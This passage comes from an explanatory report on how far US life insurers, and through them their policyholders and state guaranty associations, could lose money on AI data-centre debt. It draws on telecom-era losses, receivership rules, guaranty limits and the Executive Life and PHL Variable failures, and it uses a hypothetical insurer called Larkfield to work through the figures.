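Bond defaults were only part of insurers' troubles in those years. In the first half of 2002, 130 companies with 85% of the industry's assets had net capital losses of $11.6 billion on shares and bonds, against operating earnings of $6.3 billion. They still paid $5.5 billion in dividends, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Capital Losses Reduce Industry Surplus in First Half of 2002* (2002). After nine months the losses had reached $18 billion, more than in the two worst previous full years combined, according to ThinkAdvisor's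 *Capital Losses Devastate Industry Surplus* (2003). Falling share prices also made it expensive for insurers to back the minimum death benefits they had promised variable-annuity customers. In the year to September 2002, the capital of 181 life insurers fell by 5.8%, and 19 of them lost a quarter or more, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Agency Reports Drop in Life Capital Levels* (2003).

Published results made the damage look smaller than it was. The rating agency Fitch found that insurers had used reinsurance, accounting changes and sales of shares that had risen in value to improve their 2002 earnings. Their asset valuation reserves ran down and their RBC ratios fell materially, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Fitch* (2003). In 2001, insurers' capital had fallen from 14.3% to 12.9% of what they owed policyholders, but a change in the NAIC's rules made their RBC ratios look better, according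 to ThinkAdvisor's *Analysts* (2002).

Life insurers' realised investment losses then fell from $12 billion in 2002 to $3 billion in 2003, by Fitch's count. The insurers took in $1 billion from their parent companies in 2002, but in 2003 they paid out $5 billion more in dividends than they received in new capital, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Fitch* (2004).

If life insurers lost the same share of capital today as they lost on bonds in 2001–02, 11.5%, the industry would lose about $62 billion. If they own $165 billion of public AI infrastructure debt, the highest figure that Barclays' 15% supports, they would have to lose 38% of it to reach that total. That would take very widespread defaults, including by borrowers with strong ratings. If they own less, the percentage would have to be higher. The $165 billion excludes private loans, and counting them would lower the percentage.

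The telecom comparison is therefore fairly reassuring for the industry as a whole, but less so for a concentrated insurer. A company with a holding worth 105% of its surplus would match the worst result of 2002 if it lost 44% of that holding. The industry's surplus is also proportionally smaller now, at roughly 10% of its other funding, judging by the NAIC's figures for cash and investments, compared with 12.9% of policyholder liabilities at the end of 2001. The two measures differ somewhat, but the same percentage loss on assets would probably use up a larger share of insurers' capital today.

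### Why hyperscalers may prevent large losses

Many telecom companies of the 1990s had little income apart from the networks they were borrowing to build. But Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta earn most of their money from existing businesses. If demand for AI disappoints, they can cut spending on new data centres and use the cash to pay rent on the ones they already lease.

Hyperscalers' contracts also commit them to pay whether or not they use what they have rented. To a lender, the $3 trillion of commitments that worries the Fed is largely promises to keep paying. If hyperscalers keep all those promises to Larkfield, it can lose money only on its $1 billion of developer loans. Even if all of those loans defaulted and Larkfield recovered half the money, it would lose $0.5 billion, or about 6% of its surplus.

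The weakness in this argument is that the same cash flow has to cover many obligations. Lichtenberg reports that Fed Governor Michael Barr said the seven largest AI firms' own debt was likely to pass $800 billion by the end of 2026. Their leases, contracts and guarantees add to that. The companies' finances also differ. Oracle has much less income from older businesses than Microsoft does, so an insurer should not treat their obligations as equally safe.

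A hyperscaler's promise also does little for lenders it doesn't cover, such as those who lend to a developer whose tenant is an unrated AI company, or who hold a bond that outlasts both the lease and the guarantee. The Fed named life insurers as holders of the riskier slices of data-centre debt, where such gaps are most common. If Larkfield's entire $5 billion were in loans like these, with the same defaults and recoveries as on its developer loans, it would lose $2.5 billion, or 31% of its surplus, even if every hyperscaler paid on time.

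## What policyholders could lose

Larkfield Life, the hypothetical insurer, could lose $2.5 billion on loans to data-centre developers and still pay every policyholder in full. Policyholders lose promised money only after an insurer has used up its surplus, and even then they legally rank ahead of most other creditors.

### The order in which losses fall

An investment loss first reduces the insurer's earnings for the year, and a larger one also reduces its surplus, which belongs to the shareholders. They may go without dividends for a few years or have to put in more money.

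Once an insurer's surplus has gone, state receivership law, rather than federal bankruptcy law, governs who gets what is left, as Locke Lord's *PHL Variable Insurance Company* (2024) explains. The costs of the receivership are generally paid first, then policyholders, then ordinary creditors such as suppliers and unsecured lenders. Shareholders come last. *Suze Orman Warns an Annuity Is Only as Good as Its Insurer* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calls an annuity buyer "a general creditor", which understates the buyer's priority.

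Suppose Larkfield owes $88 billion of its $92 billion in liabilities to policyholders and the other $4 billion to ordinary creditors. The table excludes the costs of the receivership.

| Loss on Larkfield's $100 billion of assets | Surplus left | Ordinary creditors get | Policyholders' claims covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $3 billion | $4 billion | All |
| $10 billion | None | $2 billion | All |
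| $12 billion | None | Nothing | All |
| $20 billion | None | Nothing | $80 billion, or 91% |

The loss in the first row is Larkfield's entire holding of AI infrastructure debt. Policyholders would be in danger only if Larkfield also had large losses elsewhere or held much more of this debt.

Lenders that take collateral can be repaid before policyholders. If the $4 billion were a secured loan from a Federal Home Loan Bank, the bank could collect all of it from the pledged assets. After a $12 billion loss, policyholders would then have $84 billion to cover claims of $88 billion. Funding agreements, the contracts behind the notes that insurers sell to professional investors, can also leave less for policyholders where a state ranks them equally with policies. An NAIC task force asked regulators how receiverships would treat these notes, and 13 states replied.

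### What different customers have at stake

| Customer | Who bears investment losses while the insurer is solvent | What the customer could lose if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed or fixed indexed annuity | The insurer | Savings above the state's limit, and access to the money for a time |
| Life cover | The insurer | Part of a large death benefit or cash value |
| Participating policy | The insurer and, through lower dividends, the customer | Future dividends, and guaranteed benefits above the limit |
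| Variable annuity or variable life | Mostly the customer | Guarantees that the general account backs |
| Pension transferred to an insurer | The insurer | Part of a large pension |

Participating policies pay dividends when the insurer does better than it assumed, and the insurer sets the dividend each year. A bad year for data-centre loans could therefore reduce these customers' dividends even if the insurer stays financially sound. If an insurer cuts a customer's dividend from $2,000 to $1,500, the customer gets $500 less, but the insurer hasn't broken any promise. Fixed-annuity customers face a similar but smaller risk, because the insurer can usually offer a lower rate once the guaranteed period ends.

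Life cover can matter more to a policyholder than the policy's cash value, because someone who has become ill since buying a policy may be unable to get another one. Customers of a failing insurer should normally keep paying their premiums, because a policy that lapses also loses its guaranty protection.

Customers with variable products bear the gains and losses in their separate accounts, which the insurer's other creditors generally cannot reach. But a guaranteed minimum income or death benefit depends on the insurer's general account.

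When an employer transfers its pension scheme to an insurer, the retirees lose the protection of the federal pension insurer. They depend instead on the life insurer, which sometimes keeps a separate account that backs only their pensions, and on their state's guaranty association if the insurer fails. A pension of $1,500 a month might be worth about $200,000 to a 70-year-old, which is below the usual limit on the association's coverage. An executive with a pension four times as large would have much more at risk, because the association would not cover the amount above the limit.

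### What happens when an insurer fails

1. The state insurance commissioner steps in, often after the insurer's RBC ratio has fallen. If private pressure doesn't work, the commissioner asks a court to put the company into *rehabilitation*, which gives the commissioner control of it.
2. The court may impose a *moratorium*, a limit on withdrawals and some other payments. Customers in hardship can usually ask for an exception.
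3. The commissioner looks for a buyer, new capital or a plan that would let the company recover.
4. If nothing works, the court orders *liquidation* and finds the company insolvent. That order generally triggers guaranty-association cover.
5. The guaranty associations pay claims and continue policies up to their limits. Where they can, they transfer the policies to a healthy insurer.
6. The liquidator sells the remaining assets and pays a share of the claims above those limits.

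Courts don't always grant commissioners a moratorium on surrenders. In September 2026 South Carolina's commissioner, Michael Wise, moved to put Atlantic Coast Life and a related reinsurer into rehabilitation. A judge then refused to freeze surrenders, finding that the court had no authority to do so at that stage, according to Insurance Journal's *SC Judge Blocks Commissioner's Moratorium on Atlantic Coast Life Policy Surrenders* (2026). The companies' owner, A-Cap, called the ruling a victory and is in talks to sell them. The state's insurance department says it is still deeply concerned about the two companies' finances.

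A freeze on withdrawals hurts customers who need their money, but it can protect those who would otherwise be last to leave. Suppose an insurer owes its customers $100 million and has $90 million. If customers owed half of that $100 million withdraw in full, $40 million remains for the rest, who get 80 cents on the dollar. With a freeze, everyone could get 90 cents. But if the insurer turns out to be solvent, the freeze has kept people from their savings unnecessarily.

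### Guaranty associations and their limits

Every state has a life and health guaranty association, and nearly every insurer licensed to sell life insurance or annuities there must belong to it. The association that pays is typically the one in the state where the customer lives on the date of liquidation, according to NOLHGA's *PHL Variable Insurance Company in Rehabilitation* (2026), even if the customer bought the policy in another state.

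State guaranty associations typically cover up to $250,000 for annuities and $300,000 for life insurance, according to the Connecticut Insurance Department's *PHL Is in Rehabilitation* (2026). Some states have higher limits, but California covers only part of a contract, even a small one.

| State | Annuity | Death benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Most states | $250,000 | $300,000 |
| California | 80% of the value, up to $250,000 | 80% of the benefit, up to $300,000 |
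| Connecticut, New York and Washington | $500,000 | $500,000 |

Limits on the cash value of life insurance are often lower, commonly $100,000. The limits generally apply to each person at each failed company, so a second annuity from the same insurer adds no protection. Fitzgerald suggests splitting a $600,000 retirement fund among three insurers, at $200,000 each. This protects the fund even if all three fail, but only if they are separate companies under the guaranty rules, not three brand names for one insurer.

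A customer's protection can also change if they move to another state, even if their contract stays the same. A retiree with a $400,000 annuity is fully covered in New York, but would have $150,000 above the limit after moving to a state that covers $250,000.

### A $400,000 annuity in a failed insurer

Suppose the retiree moves, the insurer fails, and its estate can pay 80% of policyholders' claims. The guaranty association covers the first $250,000 in full. The retiree claims the other $150,000 from the estate and gets 80% of it, or $120,000. The retiree therefore recovers $370,000 and loses $30,000, or 7.5% of the $400,000 annuity.

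The association takes over the retiree's claim for the $250,000 it covers, so the retiree cannot also claim that amount from the estate. The association recovers 80% of it, or $200,000, from the estate and bears the remaining $50,000.

| Annuity and cover | Association covers | Estate pays on the rest | Customer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000, limit of $250,000 | $250,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 |
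| $400,000, limit of $500,000 | $400,000 | Nothing needed | Nothing |
| $200,000 in California | $160,000 | $32,000 | $8,000 |

If the estate paid only 60%, the loss in the first row would double to $60,000. For someone already drawing an income, the limit usually applies to the total value of the future payments. If the estate paid 80%, a monthly income of $2,500 from the $400,000 annuity would fall to about $2,310.

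A delay in payment can cost the retiree as much as the shortfall. If the $120,000 arrives five years late and without interest, it is worth about $94,000 today, discounted at 5% a year, which brings the retiree's loss to about $56,000. The association may also guarantee a lower rate of interest than the original contract promised.

Three North Carolina insurers show how long each stage can last. Regulators took control of Colorado Bankers Life, Bankers Life and Southland National in June 2019, after the insurers had lent heavily to other companies belonging to their owner, Greg Lindberg. A court did not order the first two into liquidation until November 2024. Another insurer, Continental General, took on nearly all of the guaranty associations' remaining obligations to those two insurers' customers from January 2026, according to NOLHGA's *Global Bankers Insurance Group (North Carolina)*.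 At Southland, which sold mostly small burial policies, the transfer took effect almost three years after the May 2023 liquidation order, NOLHGA (2026) reported in June.

The retiree could therefore realistically have limited access to the money for several years. The covered $250,000 should become available well before the last of the $120,000, because the association doesn't have to wait for the liquidator to sell every asset.

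### Executive Life

California regulators took over Executive Life Insurance Company in April 1991. The insurer had put more than half of its assets into junk bonds, and when their prices collapsed, customers rushed to withdraw. The state froze surrenders. It kept paying death benefits in full, but at first it paid annuity holders only 70% of their monthly income. Some annuity holders were pensioners whose former employers had replaced their company pensions with Executive Life annuities.

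A French-led group of investors bought the junk bonds for about $3.25 billion. In September 1993, nearly two and a half years after the takeover, the policies moved to a new insurer, Aurora National Life. Customers could accept a restructured policy or take a smaller amount in cash. Guaranty associations topped up benefits within their limits, so most people with small contracts lost little or nothing, while many with large ones took permanent cuts. The bonds later recovered strongly, and much of the gain went to the investors.

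The company's New York sister took far longer to resolve. Regulators kept paying its annuities in full for two decades, until it became clear the money would run out. After the liquidation took effect in 2013, most annuitants kept their full payments, but about 1,500 had theirs cut. Many of them were accident victims living on large legal settlements. The guaranty associations had set up a company to pay the annuities, and it transferred the last $1.1 billion of them to Pacific Life on 1 July 2026, according to NOLHGA (2026).

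Executive Life is the closer of the two cases to a collapse in AI debt, because its trouble came from its investments. It had invested heavily in a fast-growing kind of high-yield debt, and when customers lost confidence, a slump in prices turned into permanent losses. But more than half of its assets were junk bonds. Athene's digital infrastructure holdings are probably less than a tenth of its assets, even on Barclays's estimate, and strong companies may owe or guarantee much of the money. AI debt could be harder to sell, however. Executive Life's bonds had a public market, whereas a liquidator might struggle to find any buyer for a loan to a half-built data centre.

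### PHL Variable

PHL Variable, a Connecticut insurer, has been in rehabilitation since 20 May 2024. The court's moratorium capped benefits at $250,000 or $300,000, depending on the policy, according to Claims Journal's *Golden Gate Sued Over Insurer's $2.2 Billion Capital Shortfall* (2026). Most customers have policies below those amounts and have continued to receive their regular payments and death benefits. But Law360's *Policyholders Say RICO Plot 'Pillaged' Insurer's Assets* describes a lawsuit by people who hold a combined $5 million in policies and whose benefits the moratorium capped at $300,000.

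Regulators initially put the company's deficit at about $900 million and projected that its assets could run out by 2030 with $1.46 billion still owed, according to Insurance Business' *PHL Variable prepares for liquidation amid buyer search* (2026). Audited accounts later showed liabilities of $6.05 billion and a deficit of $2.294 billion, according to Mealey's *PHL Audit Shows $6B In Liabilities, $2.3B Negative Surplus Amid Rehabilitation* (2026). Its assets therefore covered about 62% of what it owed.

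Connecticut's insurance commissioner was supposed to prepare a rehabilitation plan for PHL Variable within 12 months. On 31 December 2025, after 19 months, the commissioner told the court that no plan was feasible. An investment banker had tried to sell the business, but the estate could not fund a deal that would give policyholders more than the guaranty associations would, according to the Connecticut Insurance Department's *PHL Variable Insurance Company Rehabilitation*. Earlier that month the court loosened the moratorium, and some policyholders have since been able to change their policies or withdraw money.

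The liquidation has also been delayed. Hartford Business Journal's *PHL Variable liquidation now expected in 2027* reports that the date depends on NOLHGA's search for an insurer to take on the guaranteed policies. The Connecticut Insurance Department had earlier said it expected the liquidation order in the first half of 2027. Guaranty cover starts only with that order, so some customers will have waited about three years for it.

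Hilton (2026), in *CT commissioner*, reports an official estimate that the associations will fully cover about 70% of policyholders. The other 30% will get at least their state's limit and may get more from the estate. Regulators are working on an "enhanced liquidation plan", which might continue some benefits above the limits. If a family were owed a $1 million death benefit in a state with a $300,000 limit, and the estate paid 62% of the amount above the limit, they would receive $734,000. The 62% figure could change a good deal before anyone is paid.

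PHL's case resembles the worries about AI debt mainly in who controlled the insurer's money. PHL's troubles began before Nassau Financial Group, a subsidiary of the private-equity firm Golden Gate Capital, bought it in 2016. State authorities said that investments under the new owner then did worse than expected, and that deals with reinsurers inside the group failed to safeguard enough capital. Policyholders who sued in September 2026 allege that the owners used PHL's money to buy Nassau's own credit products and collected millions of dollars in fees. Nassau said the claims "are without merit", according to Claims Journal.

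Nobody has linked PHL's losses to data centres. Much of its burden comes from old life policies, including some that investors arranged on strangers' lives to collect the death benefits. The case is less useful as evidence of what AI debt might do than of how slowly a receivership can move and how much a deficit can grow once outsiders examine the books.

### The argument that this is an AI bailout

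In August 2026 David Dayen, executive editor of the magazine The American Prospect, argued that the guaranty system could leave taxpayers paying for failed AI investments. He relied on *Private Credit's State Backstop* (Granato and Drall, 2026). In their account, a private-equity firm that owns an insurer earns fees and a spread on risky loans, some of them to data centres. If the loans go bad and the insurer fails, a guaranty association protects the customers and charges other insurers for the cost. In most states those insurers can then deduct the charge from their state taxes.

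Tax credits are the strongest part of the argument. Dayen says that 44 states let insurers recover the whole charge over time. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), an interview with the two researchers, the host put the number at 40. Granato said that insurers take the credits over roughly five to ten years and lose only the use of the money in the meantime.

If an insurer pays $100 million and gets it back in five equal yearly tax credits, the delay reduces the credits' value to about $87 million at 5% interest. Spread over ten years, they are worth about $77 million. In states that offer these credits, taxpayers would bear roughly 77% to 87% of the cost, and other insurers the rest. In states without them, insurers bear the full cost and may pass some of it on to their customers.

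KBRA, which earns fees from rating private credit, replied on the industry's side in *Private Credit and Life Insurer Solvency* (2026). The paper calls the associations a last resort and says they are funded through charges on insurers, "not through taxpayer appropriations". This is accurate, but it doesn't answer the point about tax credits. A state that collects $87 million less in tax has paid for most of the rescue, even if its legislature never appropriated any money. KBRA's better objection is that the bailout argument depends on a series of events: bad loans, too little capital, an insolvency, and a large loss to the associations.

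The associations cover policyholders only up to the limits and owe nothing to ordinary creditors, so Dayen also overstates what they pay when he writes that state funds pay "all" of a failed insurer's liabilities. The limits have already affected PHL's larger customers. The associations don't rescue the owner either, which would lose its stake but keep the fees and dividends it had already received.

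Dayen reports the researchers' estimate that private credit default rates above 15% could make insurers insolvent. This figure is harder to judge. If Larkfield put its entire $100 billion into private credit, 15% of it defaulted and Larkfield recovered half of the defaulted amount, it would lose $7.5 billion and have $0.5 billion of surplus left. Regulators would have to take it over, but it could still cover what it owed. At the same default rate, an insurer would be insolvent if its surplus were only 5% of its assets, it held half of its money in private credit and it recovered 30% of the defaulted amount. The 15% estimate is plausible for insurers with little surplus and large private credit holdings, but much too low for most others.

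Some insurers hold large amounts of private credit. Cohen cites a report that it makes up about 45% of Delaware Life's nearly $42 billion of debt investments, up from 9% in 2014. Dayen quotes researchers' finding that in 2024 insurers newly owned by private-equity firms put 49.5% of their new investment into privately placed assets, compared with around 14% at insurers without private-equity ties. Both categories include many sound loans to companies unconnected with AI.

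Granato and Drall's argument about incentives is stronger. An association charges insurers according to their share of premiums, so a cautious company pays as much as a reckless one with the same premiums. Customers also have little reason to study an insurer's investments when they expect a guarantee to protect them. The researchers propose charging insurers for risk before a failure and making an insurer's parent pay part of the cost after one. Under the second proposal, Apollo could lose more than its stake if Athene failed, which would give it a stronger reason to be careful.

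It is mostly fair to call the system a taxpayer-backed guarantee for annuity customers, but "AI bailout" is an exaggeration because the associations would pay nothing to developers or chip owners.

### Whether the associations could handle a large failure

The associations keep little money in reserve and instead charge their member insurers after one fails. Most states cap each insurer's yearly charge at about 2% of its recent average premiums in the state. Americans bought $461 billion of annuities in 2025, so 2% would come to about $9 billion a year nationwide. The usable amount is probably lower, because some premiums don't count and each association charges its members only to cover customers in its own state.

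NOLHGA says it has helped its members provide more than $30.44 billion in benefits since 1983, in over 100 multistate insolvencies that affected more than 3.2 million policyholders. That total is about half of what one large annuity company, American Equity, owed in March 2026, when it had $58.86 billion of statutory liabilities by Fitzgerald's figures.

The next table uses two real insurers only for their size; neither is failing. It assumes the associations must cover the whole shortfall and can raise $9 billion a year.

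| Size of the failed insurer | Assets 10% short | Assets 38% short, as at PHL |
|---|---|---|
| American Equity, $59 billion | $6 billion, or 8 months of charges | $22 billion, or 2.5 years |
| Athene, $387 billion | $39 billion, or over 4 years | $147 billion, or 16 years |

A company like Athene would have a 38% shortfall only if its losses went far beyond its AI infrastructure debt. The table also overstates the associations' task in one way, because they would not cover amounts above their limits. They could borrow against future charges and spread the cost over many years, since most annuity holders don't need all their money at once.

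If several insurers failed together, the state guaranty associations would have less money for each failure, because the same $9 billion a year would have to cover them all. The surviving insurers would have to provide that money during a slump that had probably damaged their own data-centre loans. In Dayen's article, Granato asks how every state could have managed its own part of the insurer AIG's collapse in 2008 if the federal government had not rescued the company. The associations coordinate through NOLHGA and have dealt with the failure of Executive Life, but they have never handled the failure of an insurer as large as Athene.
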